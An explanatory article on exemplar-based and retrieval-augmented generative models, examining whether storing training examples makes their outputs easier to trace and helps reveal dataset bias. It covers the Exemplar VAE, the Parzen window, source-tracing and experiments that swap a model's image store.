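# Are generative models that store their training examples more interpretable, and do they help find dataset bias?

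## How a generative model can keep its training examples

A generative model is a program that learns from a collection of data, called its training set, and produces new data of the same kind, such as photographs of faces, handwritten digits or sentences. Mathematically, it describes a probability distribution, which developers fit to the training set. The distribution gives higher probability to items that could plausibly have belonged to the training set than to items that could not, and the model generates an item by drawing at random from this distribution. A training set may hold anything from a single image to several billion.

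In most modern systems, a neural network generates the output, and what it has learned from the training set is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Norouzi, Fleet and Norouzi point out in *Exemplar VAE* (2020) that one can discard the dataset after training and generate from the network alone. Such a model is weight-only. Other models keep a store of exemplars, which are individual data items usually taken from the training set, and use it each time they generate something. Norouzi and colleagues built a model of this second kind and wrote at the end of their paper that it is "somewhat more interpretable" and may help people discover bias, but they ran no experiment on either point. Whether they were right depends on how far the stored examples determine the output, and on what "interpretable" and "bias" mean.

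### The general formula

An exemplar-based generative model works in two steps. It picks an exemplar from the store at random and then transforms it, also partly at random, into a new item. The probability that this procedure ends in a particular item x is

p(x) = (1/N) Σₙ T(x | xₙ)

N is the number of exemplars in the store and xₙ is the n-th of them. T(x | xₙ) is the transition distribution, the probability of arriving at x for a model that has started from xₙ. The sign Σₙ means that one adds up this quantity over all N exemplars, and the factor 1/N reflects the assumption that each has the same chance of selection. (For continuous data such as pixel brightness these quantities are densities, not probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same.)

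Suppose a store holds four photographs, and the chances of generating x from them are 0.2, 0.04, 0 and 0. Then p(x) is 0.24 divided by 4, or 0.06. The first photograph accounts for five-sixths of p(x), and this fraction is called its exemplar share.

The formula does not specify the transformation T, and exemplar-based models differ mainly in which T they use. Norouzi and colleagues argue that a good T should give a high probability to reproducing the exemplar it starts from and should capture how the parts of a new item depend on one another. For example, if T turns the left sleeve of a coat red, it should usually turn the right sleeve red as well.

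### The Parzen window, and why it fails on images

The simplest choice of T involves no learning at all. In the Parzen window, which takes its name from the statistician Emanuel Parzen and which statisticians also call a kernel density estimator, T is usually a bell curve with its peak at the exemplar:

T(x | xₙ) is proportional to exp(−‖x − xₙ‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖x − xₙ‖ is the straight-line distance between the two items. For images, it is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. The number σ sets the width of the curve. To generate a new item from this model, a program copies an exemplar and adds a little independent noise to every number in it. The method works well for data with one or two dimensions, such as people's heights and ages.

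It does badly on images, partly because the curve is so inflexible. It can only add static to a stored photograph, so it can't produce a new face at any setting of σ. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) explains that when σ is small enough to make the static invisible, the pictures look excellent because they are copies, but the model gives very little probability to real images outside its store. A larger σ spreads the probability further but makes the static visible.

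Pixel distance is also a poor measure of similarity between images. Theis and colleagues cut a window of 28 by 28 pixels from the corner of each of 50,000 small photographs, shifted the window diagonally by one to four pixels, and found the original window closest to each shifted one. In the examples they show, a barely visible shift of two pixels was enough to make a window from a different photograph the closest match. They also found that even for patches of 6 by 6 pixels, a Parzen window would need an infeasible number of samples to come close to the true probabilities.

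They also tested a Parzen window on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With its peaks at real training digits, it scored 243 on test digits (the score is an average log-probability, and higher is better). When they put the peaks at 10,000 averages of similar digits, the score rose to 313, so real examples are not the best thing to store under this fixed rule.

### From pure storage to pure weights

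One way around this difficulty is to store smaller pieces. *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (Qiu, Kutulakos and Lindell, 2026) does this with a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it over many small steps. A trained network usually estimates the clean image at each step, but Qiu and colleagues use a formula instead. They cut one photograph into overlapping patches and store them. At each step, the method replaces every noisy patch with a weighted average of the stored patches. The weights come from the same bell curve as in the Parzen window, so the closest patches get the most weight. The method then blends the overlapping results, working from coarse to fine to preserve the overall layout. Without any training, it matches or beats single-image diffusion models that take hours to train.

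When applied to whole images, however, the exact formula can only reproduce its training examples, according to *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026). Trained networks can produce new images, and researchers have proposed many modifications to bring the formula closer to what networks do. *Fast and Scalable Analytical Diffusion* (2026) reports that one variant produced disjointed "patch-collages", in which human hands from the training set appeared where they didn't belong. Systems of this kind create new images by recombining stored pieces, which works for textures and landscapes but less well for subjects with a definite anatomy, such as people.

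The other approach is to let a network learn the transformation. Many such models are autoencoders, which consist of two networks. The encoder turns a data item into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and the decoder turns a code back into a data item. The two networks are trained together to reproduce their input. Because the code is short, it has to keep what distinguishes one item from another and can drop much of the rest. The Exemplar VAE is a variational autoencoder, a kind that uses random codes. Its codes have 40 numbers, while an image of a digit has 784 pixels. Similar items tend to get nearby codes, so the distance between codes is a more useful measure of similarity than the distance between pixels.

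Nearest-neighbour search finds the stored items whose codes are closest to a given code. For large stores, programs use approximate versions that skip most of the comparisons and occasionally miss the true nearest item. Retrieval-augmented image and language models use this search to find several examples relevant to the task and pass them to a network as additional input. Models whose output depends on both weights and a store are called semi-parametric. They fall between models that rely only on weights and models that rely only on stored examples.

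| Design | What the model keeps | How it makes an output |
|---|---|---|
| Copying patches (Qiu and colleagues) | Examples, cut into pieces | A fixed formula blends the stored pieces that best match |
| Learned transformation of a drawn exemplar (Norouzi and colleagues) | Examples and weights | The program draws one exemplar and a network alters it |
| Conditioning on retrieved examples | Examples and weights | A search finds relevant examples and a network takes them as extra input |
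| Weights alone | Weights | A network turns random noise or a prompt into an output |

"Exemplar-based" also has an older meaning in cognitive psychology that is unrelated to storage. It describes a learner that judges a new item by its overall similarity to items seen before, rather than by a rule. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, illustrate the difference with invented labels. The learner sees a green diamond called a "dax", then a purple circle and a purple diamond that are both called "feps", and has to name a green circle. A learner that has found the colour rule will call it a dax, but similarity gives no clear answer because the green circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep. Standard neural networks, which keep only weights, tended to rely on similarity, so exemplar-like behaviour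 is not evidence that a model stores examples.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Papers often call a model interpretable without saying in what sense. Lipton (2016) objected to this in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* and asked that every such claim define the term. For generative models, it helps to distinguish three definitions.

In the most literal sense, a model is interpretable if a person can read its parts. Lipton calls this decomposability, meaning that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A stored photograph easily meets this standard, while a single weight among millions does not. But a model with readable parts can still be hard to understand as a whole. Lipton notes that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network, and the same is presumably true of a store of a million photographs. The procedure may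 stay clear at any size. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of nearest-neighbour classification, which finds the stored item most similar to a new one and assigns the new one the same class. People can understand this procedure even if they could never carry it out by hand.

"Interpretable" can also mean that we can trace an output to its source. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes attribution to input features, to training data and to components inside the network. Naming the exemplar behind a generated face is attribution to training data, and it doesn't identify which part of the network produced a feature such as the smile.

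A more demanding meaning of interpretability is that a person can predict what the model will do. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) treats this as necessary but not sufficient, because a user may predict the outputs correctly without understanding how the model arrives at them. It is also impossible to check the predictions exhaustively, since even black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels have 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible versions. Because a generative model's individual outputs are random, a person has to predict tendencies instead, such as what the model would produce more or less often if someone deleted a hundred exemplars.

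A Parzen window does well on all three counts because its parts are training examples, each output is a noisy copy of one of them, and simple arithmetic gives the effect of deleting one. If the model also passes the stored examples through a large decoder, a person can still read them and trace which one was drawn, but can no longer tell from looking at an example what the decoder will produce.

### Faithful explanations

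An explanation that names a source can also be wrong. Researchers who study language software distinguish an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper's worst case is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that does not match how the model made the prediction.

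The plausible explanation for a generated face is the training face that looks most like it. A faithful explanation identifies what produced the face, either the exemplar the model started from or the training images without which the output would have been different. These may not be the same images. The two-pixel experiment shows how easily a search for the closest match can return the wrong image, and a match in latent codes shows only that the network represents two items similarly.

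Testing whether an explanation is faithful is hard because nobody can observe a network's decision process directly. Researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with conclusions that vary across tasks and models. An exemplar-based model is a partial exception because the program can log which exemplar it drew, so that step needs no proxy. How the network then uses the exemplar is as hard to observe as the decision process of any other model.

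### Four kinds of dataset bias

"Bias", like "interpretable", has several meanings. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, follow an international standard and define data bias as any property of the data that, if not addressed, leads AI systems to perform better or worse for different groups. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, are concerned more broadly with how well a dataset covers the world. They trained a network to identify which of three large image collections a picture came from. It was right 82.0% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, so the collections must differ systematically in what they contain. Both views fit a working definition of bias as a systematic skew in a dataset. Four kinds of skew need separate treatment because they leave different traces in the examples.

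A dataset is imbalanced when some groups have many more examples than others, relative to a chosen reference population. One example is LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web images that developers use to train image generators. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) ran face-analysis software on 79,902 faces from the collection. One program classified 57 to 61% of the faces as male and another more than 70%, while both found White people to be the largest group, at 50 to 60%. The gap between the programs far exceeds the sampling error of about half a percentage point, so the direction of the skew is more certain than its size. If an exemplar-based model selects each stored example with equal probability, a group that makes up 2% of the store gets 2% of the draws.

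A dataset with equal numbers of men and women can still contain a misleading association, in which two attributes occur together without any real connection. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) formally defines this as an attribute, such as a photograph's background, being much more common among items with a certain label than among items in general, in the training data but not where people will use the model. The attribute is then a spurious signal, because it predicts the label in training without any real connection to it. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs that researchers use to study the problem, the largest combination of bird and background has 3,498 training images and the smallest has 56. In LAION-5B, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found that male faces were associated with anger at 0.42 and female faces with happiness at 0.19, on a scale from −1 to 1 where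 0 means no association. However, their emotion classifier is right on only 66.4% of its own test images, and if its errors differ between men and women, some of the association comes from the classifier rather than the photographs.

One group's photographs may also be darker or blurrier than another's, or its labels less accurate. Labels are often proxies for something that nobody measured. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) gives the example of a dataset that records "arrested" in place of "crime". In an experiment in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), researchers took sets of medical images, relabelled a random quarter of one group's disease cases as healthy, and compared classifiers trained on the altered labels with classifiers trained on the clean ones. The mislabelled group lost more accuracy the more easily a model could tell the groups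 apart, while the other group was mostly unharmed. Ceccon and colleagues conclude from their own tests on classifiers that skewed labels do more damage than having few examples of a group. Classifiers learn to reproduce labels, so a generator trained without labels can't be harmed this way, and having few examples of a group may matter more for it.

The last kind is absence, where a group or combination that occurs in the world has no examples. Yang and colleagues treat this separately from imbalance because a model then has to generalize to cases it has never seen. One of the image sets they use, NICO++, has no training images for some combinations of object and setting. In the formula for p(x), no term in the sum starts from a member of the missing group. Someone who looks through the stored examples can count the members of a small group, but to notice a missing group they need an outside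 list of what should be there.

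## The case that stored examples make a model easier to read

Norouzi and colleagues make their claim about interpretability and bias in the paper's broader impact statement. They write that the dataset of exemplars directly expresses much of their model, in contrast to a model that exists "solely in the weights of an amorphous non-linear neural network".

Norouzi and colleagues hedged every step of the claim. "Much of the model" implies that the rest is still in the weights, "somewhat more interpretable" gives no amount, and "may" leaves open whether the method helps discover bias at all. Their experiments measure how well the model fits new images, how useful its codes are for classification, and how much its generated images improve a classifier. No experiment has a person read the stored examples, predict an output or look for a skew in the data. NeurIPS, the conference that accepted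 the paper, published four reviews, and none mentions interpretability or bias. The reviewers argued about how much the method added to an earlier one, and whether small pictures of digits and clothes were a hard enough test. The meta-reviewer called the paper "borderline" and discussed the same two points. As far as the public record shows, nobody tested or challenged the claim before publication.

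Someone who wants to know why a weight-only model produced a certain face has to estimate which training images mattered. An exemplar-based model starts each output from an image that a person can look at, and the program can record which image it used. Suppose such a model generates images of hospital staff, and nearly all the nurses are women. An investigator can pull up the exemplars behind a hundred of these nurses, count the women among them, and compare that share with the share in the whole store. The investigator can also swap exemplars and generate again without retraining, since Norouzi and colleagues note that their model can train with one set of exemplars and generate with another. How useful these checks are depends on how the model turns an exemplar into an output.

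### From an exemplar to a new image

The Exemplar VAE makes an image in three steps:

1. The program draws one of the N training images, xₙ, with equal chances.
2. The encoder turns xₙ into its latent code μ(xₙ). The program adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each of the code's 40 numbers and so arrives at a new code z near the old one.
3. The decoder turns z into a probability distribution over images, and the program draws the new image x from it.

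A standard VAE skips the first two steps and draws z from a single bell curve centred on zero. The distribution from which a VAE draws its codes is its prior, and the Exemplar VAE has this one:

p(z) = (1/N) Σₙ r(z | xₙ), where r(z | xₙ) is proportional to exp(−‖z − μ(xₙ)‖² / 2σ²)

This is the same Parzen window method, applied to codes instead of pixels. The decoder turns the noise into a different slant or a thicker stroke instead of static. Training fits the encoder, the decoder and σ together, so nobody has to choose a measure of similarity in advance.

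The transition distribution of the general formula now has two parts:

T(x | xₙ) = ∫ r(z | xₙ) p(x | z) dz

The model generates x from an exemplar xₙ through a code z of 40 numbers, and the integral adds up the contributions from every possible z. The decoder term, p(x | z), doesn't contain xₙ, so the exemplar affects the picture only through z. Two exemplars with the same code therefore give the decoder the same input.

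### Two training rules against copying

Training adjusts a model to give high probability to the training images. An exemplar-based model stores all of these images, so it can do this simply by learning to reproduce each one exactly and assigning nearly all its probability to the copies. Norouzi and colleagues report that plain training often led to "massive overfitting" of this kind.

Their main remedy is leave-one-out. When the program computes the probability of a training image, it takes that image out of the store, so the model has to build it from the others. Training then maximizes

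Σᵢ log [ (1/(N − 1)) Σₙ≠ᵢ T(xᵢ | xₙ) ]

On MNIST, the lower bound on the average log-probability of a test digit rose from −101.33 to −82.35 nats. Each extra nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7, so a gain of 19 nats raises the bound for a typical digit by a factor of more than 100 million. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, the bound rose from −139.12 to −105.80 nats.

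The other rule, subsampling, models each training image using only a random subset of the remaining ones. It has a much smaller effect: using half of the exemplars changed the MNIST score from −82.35 to −82.09, and using a tenth gave −82.20. After training, the model uses the full store again.

A large store also makes training slow, because the program has to compare each code with every exemplar. For the bigger networks, the program compares each code with only a few of the nearest exemplars (ten for greyscale images). Norouzi and colleagues argue that this is enough because only the nearest bell curves matter in a space with many dimensions. If they are right, a handful of exemplars accounts for almost all of the probability of any one code, which makes those exemplars easier to identify.

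With these rules in place, the exemplar prior beat the single bell curve on all three greyscale datasets and with all four network designs. The margin on MNIST was 2.4 nats for the simplest network and only 0.25 for the most powerful, PixelSNAIL, which generates an image pixel by pixel, using the pixels already in place. The PixelSNAIL results are also the paper's best evidence that a store can keep examples relevant. A decoder this strong can produce good images without using its code, in which case an exemplar could explain nothing about the output. This decoder did not use its code on Omniglot when the prior was the single bell curve, and none of the code's 40 numbers varied appreciably from image to image. An average of 25.5 of them did with the exemplar prior.

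### Two ways to name the exemplar behind an output

The simplest way is to keep a log of the draws, which costs almost nothing and can't be wrong about where the process began.

An investigator who has only the finished image, without the log, can calculate exemplar shares instead:

share of xₙ = T(x | xₙ) / Σₘ T(x | xₘ)

By Bayes' rule, this is the probability that the model drew xₙ, given that it produced x. For example, suppose the data are single numbers instead of images. The model stores the exemplars 0, 1 and 4, its transition is a bell curve with σ = 1, and it has produced 0.8.

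| Exemplar | Distance from 0.8 | exp(−distance² / 2) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.726 | 42% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.980 | 57% |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.006 | 0.3% |

If the log shows that the program started from 0, the two methods give different exemplars, because 1 has the largest share. Both are correct, since the log records one run, while the shares describe all the runs in which this model would produce 0.8. In 42 out of 100 of those runs, it would have started from 0. Always naming the exemplar with the largest share as the source would be wrong 43 times in 100.

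The log is the right tool for finding out whose photograph went into a particular picture. Shares are better for predicting what a deletion would do. If someone deletes the exemplar at 1 and leaves everything else alone, the probability density at 0.8 falls by 36%. Deleting the exemplar at 0, where this output really began, lowers it by only 14%. (Both falls are smaller than the shares because the two remaining exemplars now get half of the draws each, up from a third. In a store of 50,000 this correction is negligible, and deleting an exemplar with a share of 57% removes 57% of the probability.)

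In the Exemplar VAE, computing the exemplars' shares for a finished image requires an integral over all codes, which a program can only approximate. If the log also includes the code z, the calculation is as easy as the one in the table, because the decoder's term cancels out. The shares still depend on the encoder, so another training run could place the same exemplars at different distances from one another and give them different shares.

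Norouzi and colleagues don't report shares, but they print generated images next to the exemplars the program started from. The generated digits differ only subtly from their exemplars. The clothes and Omniglot characters vary more in style but keep the content.

They also ran an experiment that bears on the value of the log, although they designed it for another purpose. It is the closest the paper comes to testing its claim. They generated new images from labelled training images, gave each new image the label of its exemplar, and trained a classifier on both real and generated images. The classifier's error fell from 1.17% to 0.69% on MNIST, and from 8.56% to 8.16% on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes. If the model had often turned a 3 into an 8, the wrong labels should have hurt the classifier, so the exemplar's identity seems to predict at least the class of the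 output.

### Real examples and learned stand-ins

The formula for p(z) doesn't require the exemplars to be real. In *VAE with a VampPrior*, Tomczak and Welling (2017) proposed storing pseudo-inputs, artificial images whose pixels training adjusts along with the weights. They showed that the ideal prior for a given encoder is the average of its code distributions over all training images. They expected using this average to be slow and prone to overfitting, so they approximated it with 500 pseudo-inputs on most datasets.

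They also tried 500 real training images, picked at random and left unchanged. With a two-layer network on a fixed version of MNIST, the single bell curve scored −85.89, the real images −85.71 and the learned pseudo-inputs −83.19. The small store of real images hardly improved on the single bell curve, which stores no examples. This agrees with what Theis and colleagues found for the Parzen window on pixels.

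Norouzi and colleagues closed the gap by adding a way to use all the real images at once without overfitting. The results below are from their own comparison on MNIST with the simplest network.

| What the prior rests on | Test score (nats, higher is better) | Errors when classifying digits by their nearest codes |
|---|---|---|
| A single bell curve | −84.45 | 2.41% |
| Learned pseudo-inputs | −82.43 | 1.42% |
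| All real training images | −82.09 | 1.13% |

The lead of real images over pseudo-inputs is small, and one reviewer disputed it. For a two-layer network on Omniglot, Tomczak and Welling had published a score of −101.18, but Norouzi and colleagues reported −103.30 for the same method and −102.25 for their own. Against the published score, their method has no advantage. They answered in their *Author Response for “Exemplar VAEs for Exemplar based Generation and Data Augmentation”*, which NeurIPS published with the reviews, that they had run the public code and treated all methods alike. They suspected that training had stopped at a different point, and noted that for convolutional networks their reruns of the older method had beaten its published scores. A full store of real images seems to fit the data about as well as learned pseudo-inputs do.

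The choice between them then depends on other things, including readability. After training, most of the pseudo-inputs look like prototypes of digits, characters or silhouettes, though they look noisier for a small set of photographs of one man's face. A person can look through 500 prototypes in a few minutes, which nobody could do with 50,000 scans. But no one wrote or photographed a pseudo-input, and it has no caption, date or label that could help explain a skew.

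Ai, He and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *ByPE-VAE*. Their model replaces the exemplars with 500 weighted pseudo-points, chosen during training to bring the prior as close as possible to the one based on the whole dataset. On MNIST it trained 2.7 times as fast as an Exemplar VAE with 25,000 exemplars and fitted the test digits equally well. But the pseudo-points had no labels, so when Ai and colleagues wanted labelled images for training a classifier, they replaced the pseudo-points with the original training images.

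Ai and colleagues call the older model's way of obtaining pseudo-inputs "not interpretable" and present their own model as easier to understand because its points approximate all the original data. They didn't test this either. Within a year, two papers had recommended opposite designs as more interpretable, one because it kept every real image and the other because it condensed them into 500 artificial ones. The condensed version could make bias harder to find because it may leave out small groups. A group that makes up one in a thousand training images has a proportional share of only half a point out of 500, so it may not be represented unless training happens to give it a point with a small weight.

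In *VampPrior Unleashed*, Stirn, Rajagopal and colleagues (2026) developed a version of the VampPrior for single-cell biology that can leave surplus learned stand-ins, or pseudo-inputs, unused. On artificial data with three clusters, it kept three of 40 pseudo-inputs, one per cluster, while the original method spread the data over all 40. Three meaningful prototypes must be easier to read than 40 arbitrary ones. Stirn and colleagues wanted a better fit and better clusters, and they measured those but did not measure whether biologists understood the model better.

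### Copying every pixel

All of these models use a decoder to produce the picture from the exemplar. The strictest form of the idea removes the decoder and copies every pixel from a stored image, so each pixel has a known source.

Efros and Leung (1999), in *Texture Synthesis by Non-parametric Sampling*, did this for textures such as brick and bread, using one sample image. Their program starts from a seed of 3 by 3 pixels and fills in one neighbouring pixel at a time. It compares the square window around the empty pixel with every window in the sample, keeps those that match nearly as well as the best one, picks one of them at random, and copies its centre pixel. Efros and Leung reported that the program sometimes began "growing garbage", and at other times got stuck in one place and copied the sample verbatim.

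A later re-examination, *Exemplar-Based Texture Synthesis* (Aguerrebere, Gousseau and Tartavel, 2013), found that both failures were very common. The researchers gave every position in the sample its own colour and painted each new pixel in the colour of its source, so that copied regions show up as smooth patches. Larger windows made the textures look better but also made the copied regions bigger. Looser matching reduced the copying but added noise. Except for some fine-grained textures, the researchers often could not find a setting that avoided both problems.

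Lu, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Non-Parametric Sampling with Representation*, extended the method from one texture to whole datasets. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as ship, plane and dog. Their program begins with a seed of 8 by 8 pixels from a real image and works outwards. A stored patch can supply the next pixel only if it satisfies three rules:

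- **Appearance.** Its pixels must be close to those already in place around the gap, and pixels near the centre count for more.
- **Position.** It must come from roughly the same part of its own image, which keeps sky at the top and digits in the middle.
- **Content.** A separate encoder must give it a code close to that of the patch under construction. The encoder has learned to assign similar codes to altered versions of the same picture, so its codes reflect what a picture shows more than its exact colours.

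The program picks a qualifying patch at random and copies its centre pixel. On MNIST, the appearance rule alone produced a texture of squiggles. Adding the position rule produced digit-like shapes with broken strokes, and the content rule fixed most of the breaks. Lu and colleagues describe the method as training-free, but its encoder is trained.

For each pixel, the program logs the source image, its class and the coordinates. Lu and colleagues turn the log into two maps of the finished picture, one coloured by source image and one by class. They call this technique source-tracing. One generated image looks like a ship on the ocean. According to the class map, the hull and the wake came from photographs of ships, but much of the upper part came from photographs of planes, because ships and planes appear against similar skies. Someone looking for misleading associations in CIFAR-10 would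 learn of this shared background from the map, but not from the output alone.

The program assembled another picture, of a beagle, from many photographs of dogs. Lu and colleagues call this part-whole generalization, meaning that the program builds a new whole from coherent parts of several training images. Without the content rule, the same procedure used images from many different classes and produced a black blob.

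They measured the effect with entropy, which is zero when all the pixels in a neighbourhood come from one source and grows as the sources become more numerous and more evenly mixed. They computed it in 7-by-7-pixel windows and averaged the results.

| CIFAR-10 model | Entropy of source classes | Entropy of source images |
|---|---|---|
| All three rules | 1.075 | 2.496 |
| Without the content rule | 1.461 | 2.205 |
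| Copying from one chosen class only | 0 | 1.550 |

Lu and colleagues want low entropy for classes, as a sign of coherent objects, and high entropy for images, as a sign that the program isn't copying one photograph. The content rule lowers the first and raises the second, but the absolute values are less impressive. If the logarithms are natural, which the paper doesn't specify, the class entropy of 1.075 is equivalent to about three equally common classes within 49 pixels, and the image entropy of 2.496 to about twelve equally common images. The beagle's class map is more consistent than that of the average output.

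The main drawback is image quality. It is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images as a neural network encodes them; lower is better. The full model scored 60.4 on CIFAR-10. Lu and colleagues' version that copies from one chosen class had a better FID, 32.9, but did worse than the full model on the Inception Score, another common measure. They quote an FID of 25.3 for a neural network model from 2019, and neural generators have improved greatly since then.

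They also show two failures. In one, the program produced a convincing figure 8 on MNIST, and the class map was almost uniform, which looked like a good sign. But the log of source images showed that nearly every pixel came from a single training image. Source-tracing worked as intended here, because it exposed a copy that couldn't be detected from the picture or the class map. In the other, the centre of the image began as a plane, but the encoder rated it closer to a ship, so the program filled in the rest from photographs of ships. The map correctly shows that the pixels came from ships, but it can't show why the encoder rated the plane that way, because that depends on the encoder's weights.

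### The cost of staying close

One NeurIPS reviewer worried that the Exemplar VAE might do little more than copy, producing samples within an "epsilon-ball of training data points", a tiny distance from the stored images. The reviewer also thought the model might be no better than an ordinary autoencoder with a little noise in its codes. A second reviewer worried that the exemplars would tie the model to its training data and make it generalize less well.

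In their reply to NeurIPS, the authors pointed to the scores on test images. A model that only copied its training examples would score badly on these, as a narrow Parzen window and the version without leave-one-out both do. They also suggested that altering an existing example is easier to learn than generating one from nothing. The scores rule out the crudest copying but are less conclusive about mild copying, because MNIST has so many similar digits that a test digit often lies close to some training digit.

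The classifier experiment is stronger evidence that the model does more than copy its exemplars. A classifier trained only on generated digits made fewer errors than one trained only on the real digits. Near-perfect copies could at best have matched the originals, so the model must have added useful variation. Norouzi and colleagues also gave the model an image of pure noise as its first exemplar, then used each output as the next exemplar. The outputs quickly came to resemble digits, whereas a model that stayed close to its exemplar would have kept producing noise.

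That last result supports the model but weakens the claim that it is interpretable, because when noise goes in and a digit comes out, the exemplar explains almost nothing about the digit. Together with the earlier results, it suggests a tradeoff in which the more a model learns beyond its stored examples, the further its outputs can depart from their exemplars, and the less well a person can predict an output from its exemplar. This is an inference from the experiments described here, and none of these papers states it in this form or tests it. A test would need people to predict outputs from exemplars for models that differ in how far their outputs depart from the exemplars.

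The example with three numbers shows the same trade-off. If σ is 0.5, the model rarely moves far from where it starts, and the exemplar at 1 has a 77% share in the output 0.8. If σ is 3, the model's outputs range much more widely, and the shares of the exemplars at 0, 1 and 4 in that same output become 38%, 39% and 22%. The log would still record only one of them, but it would hardly matter which one.

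Copying in small pieces partly resolves the conflict between complete tracing and novelty. The beagle is new as a whole, yet each of its pixels has an exact source. But explaining that one picture takes many photographs, none of which looks much like it. Source-tracing gave its shortest and clearest answer for the 8 that the program had copied.

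## The case that the trained weights still decide much of the output

The argument is that stored examples, though a person can read them, are only part of the model, because trained networks usually determine which examples count as similar and how the model uses them. In the Exemplar VAE, for instance, an exemplar affects the picture only through its code, and Lu and colleagues' program turned a plane into a ship because of its encoder's weights.

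Larger systems are a better test of this view than models of handwritten digits. Researchers have built image and language generators that search millions of stored items, and have measured the effects of changing or removing those items.

### An image generator with a separate store

Blattmann, Rombach and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Parametric Neural Image Synthesis*, combined a diffusion model of 400 million weights with a store of 20 million crops from OpenImages, a public collection of photographs. They trained the model on photographs from a different collection, ImageNet. For each training image, the program takes three steps:

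1. CLIP turns the image into a code of 512 numbers. CLIP is a separately trained pair of networks, one for pictures and one for text, that gives similar codes to pictures and captions that match.
2. The program searches the store for the four crops whose codes are most similar to this one.
3. The diffusion network receives the codes of the four crops and learns to recover the training image from noise with their help.

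The diffusion network receives only CLIP's encoding of each crop. CLIP reduces a colour crop of 256 by 256 pixels from 196,608 numbers to 512. Whatever CLIP leaves out cannot affect the output, and a person looking at the crop can't tell what was left out. In a footnote, Blattmann and colleagues describe the store as "essentially a part of the model weights", and say that one can also regard it as a fixed table of codes.

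Blattmann and colleagues deliberately kept the store separate from the training images. They also trained a version that used ImageNet as both training set and store, and its images became much worse when they gave it the OpenImages store instead. The version with a separate store adapted well to a new one. But because of the separation, someone who looked through all 20 million crops in the store would see neither the photographs used to train the network nor the images and captions from which CLIP learned what counts as similar. If nearly all the nurses in ImageNet were women, the weights could carry that skew even if the store were perfectly balanced. Blattmann and colleagues acknowledge that the bias of the generated images depends on the training data as well as the store.

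The same network can work without any stored image, which leaves no exemplar to inspect. Because CLIP's codes for text and pictures are comparable, a user can replace the codes of retrieved crops with the code of a written prompt. For prompts describing things that don't exist, the prompt's code alone gave the best pictures, combining it with the codes of retrieved crops gave worse ones, and the retrieved crops alone gave the worst.

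### Swapping the store for paintings

The best evidence that the store matters comes from replacing it. After training a model on ImageNet, Blattmann and colleagues replaced its store with the 138,000 images of WikiArt, a collection of artworks, and left the weights unchanged. The model then produced pictures that looked like artworks, which it did not do for the same prompts with the original store.

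They also generated 50,000 images with the WikiArt store and measured how closely the images matched WikiArt as a whole. For comparison, they did the same with IC-GAN, an older generator that starts from a single example.

| Match with WikiArt | Retrieval model | IC-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 21.50 | 24.75 |
| FID computed from CLIP codes (lower is better) | 13.01 | 35.17 |
| Precision (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.47 |
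| Recall (higher is better) | 0.34 | 0.28 |

Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of the real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones. The retrieval model adapted to the new store better than IC-GAN did, but a recall of 0.34 means its outputs covered only about a third of what was in the store. The comparison also lacks a row for the same model with its old store, so we can't tell how much of the match came from the swap.

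Rombach, Blattmann and Ommer (2022), in *Text-Guided Synthesis of Artistic Images with Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models*, compared using a store of images in a given style with naming the style in the prompt. They used a larger model and generated 70 images per style with each method. A classifier trained to recognize styles nearly always scored the images from style-specific stores higher than those from prompts ending "in the style of ...". The classifier was right on 77% of its test images. Both the classifier and the generator worked from CLIP codes, which may have favoured the store, because it supplied the CLIP codes of real paintings in the right style.

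When Blattmann and colleagues swapped in a store of cartoons, the model did poorly on subjects that were missing from its training images, such as a cartoon giraffe. The store contained giraffes and the search could find them, but the network had not learned to draw one. The model could also do poorly on a group of people who appear in the store but not in the training images, although nobody tested this.

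Blattmann and colleagues considered whether stored images could show which artists deserve payment for a generated picture. They wrote that it is hard to assess what one training image contributed to an output, whereas retrieved images have "a discernible effect". But they said that how much the retrieved codes alone contribute to the output "needs further investigation". Swapping the store shows that the retrieved images affect the output, but it doesn't measure how much they affect any single picture.

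### Which stored images the program uses

The Exemplar VAE draws every stored image with the same probability, but the retrieval model does not. To generate an image without a prompt, the program first draws one stored image as a query, then retrieves the query's nearest neighbours and passes on their codes. It draws the stored image y with this probability:

p(y) = (number of training images that have y among their k nearest neighbours) / (k × number of training images)

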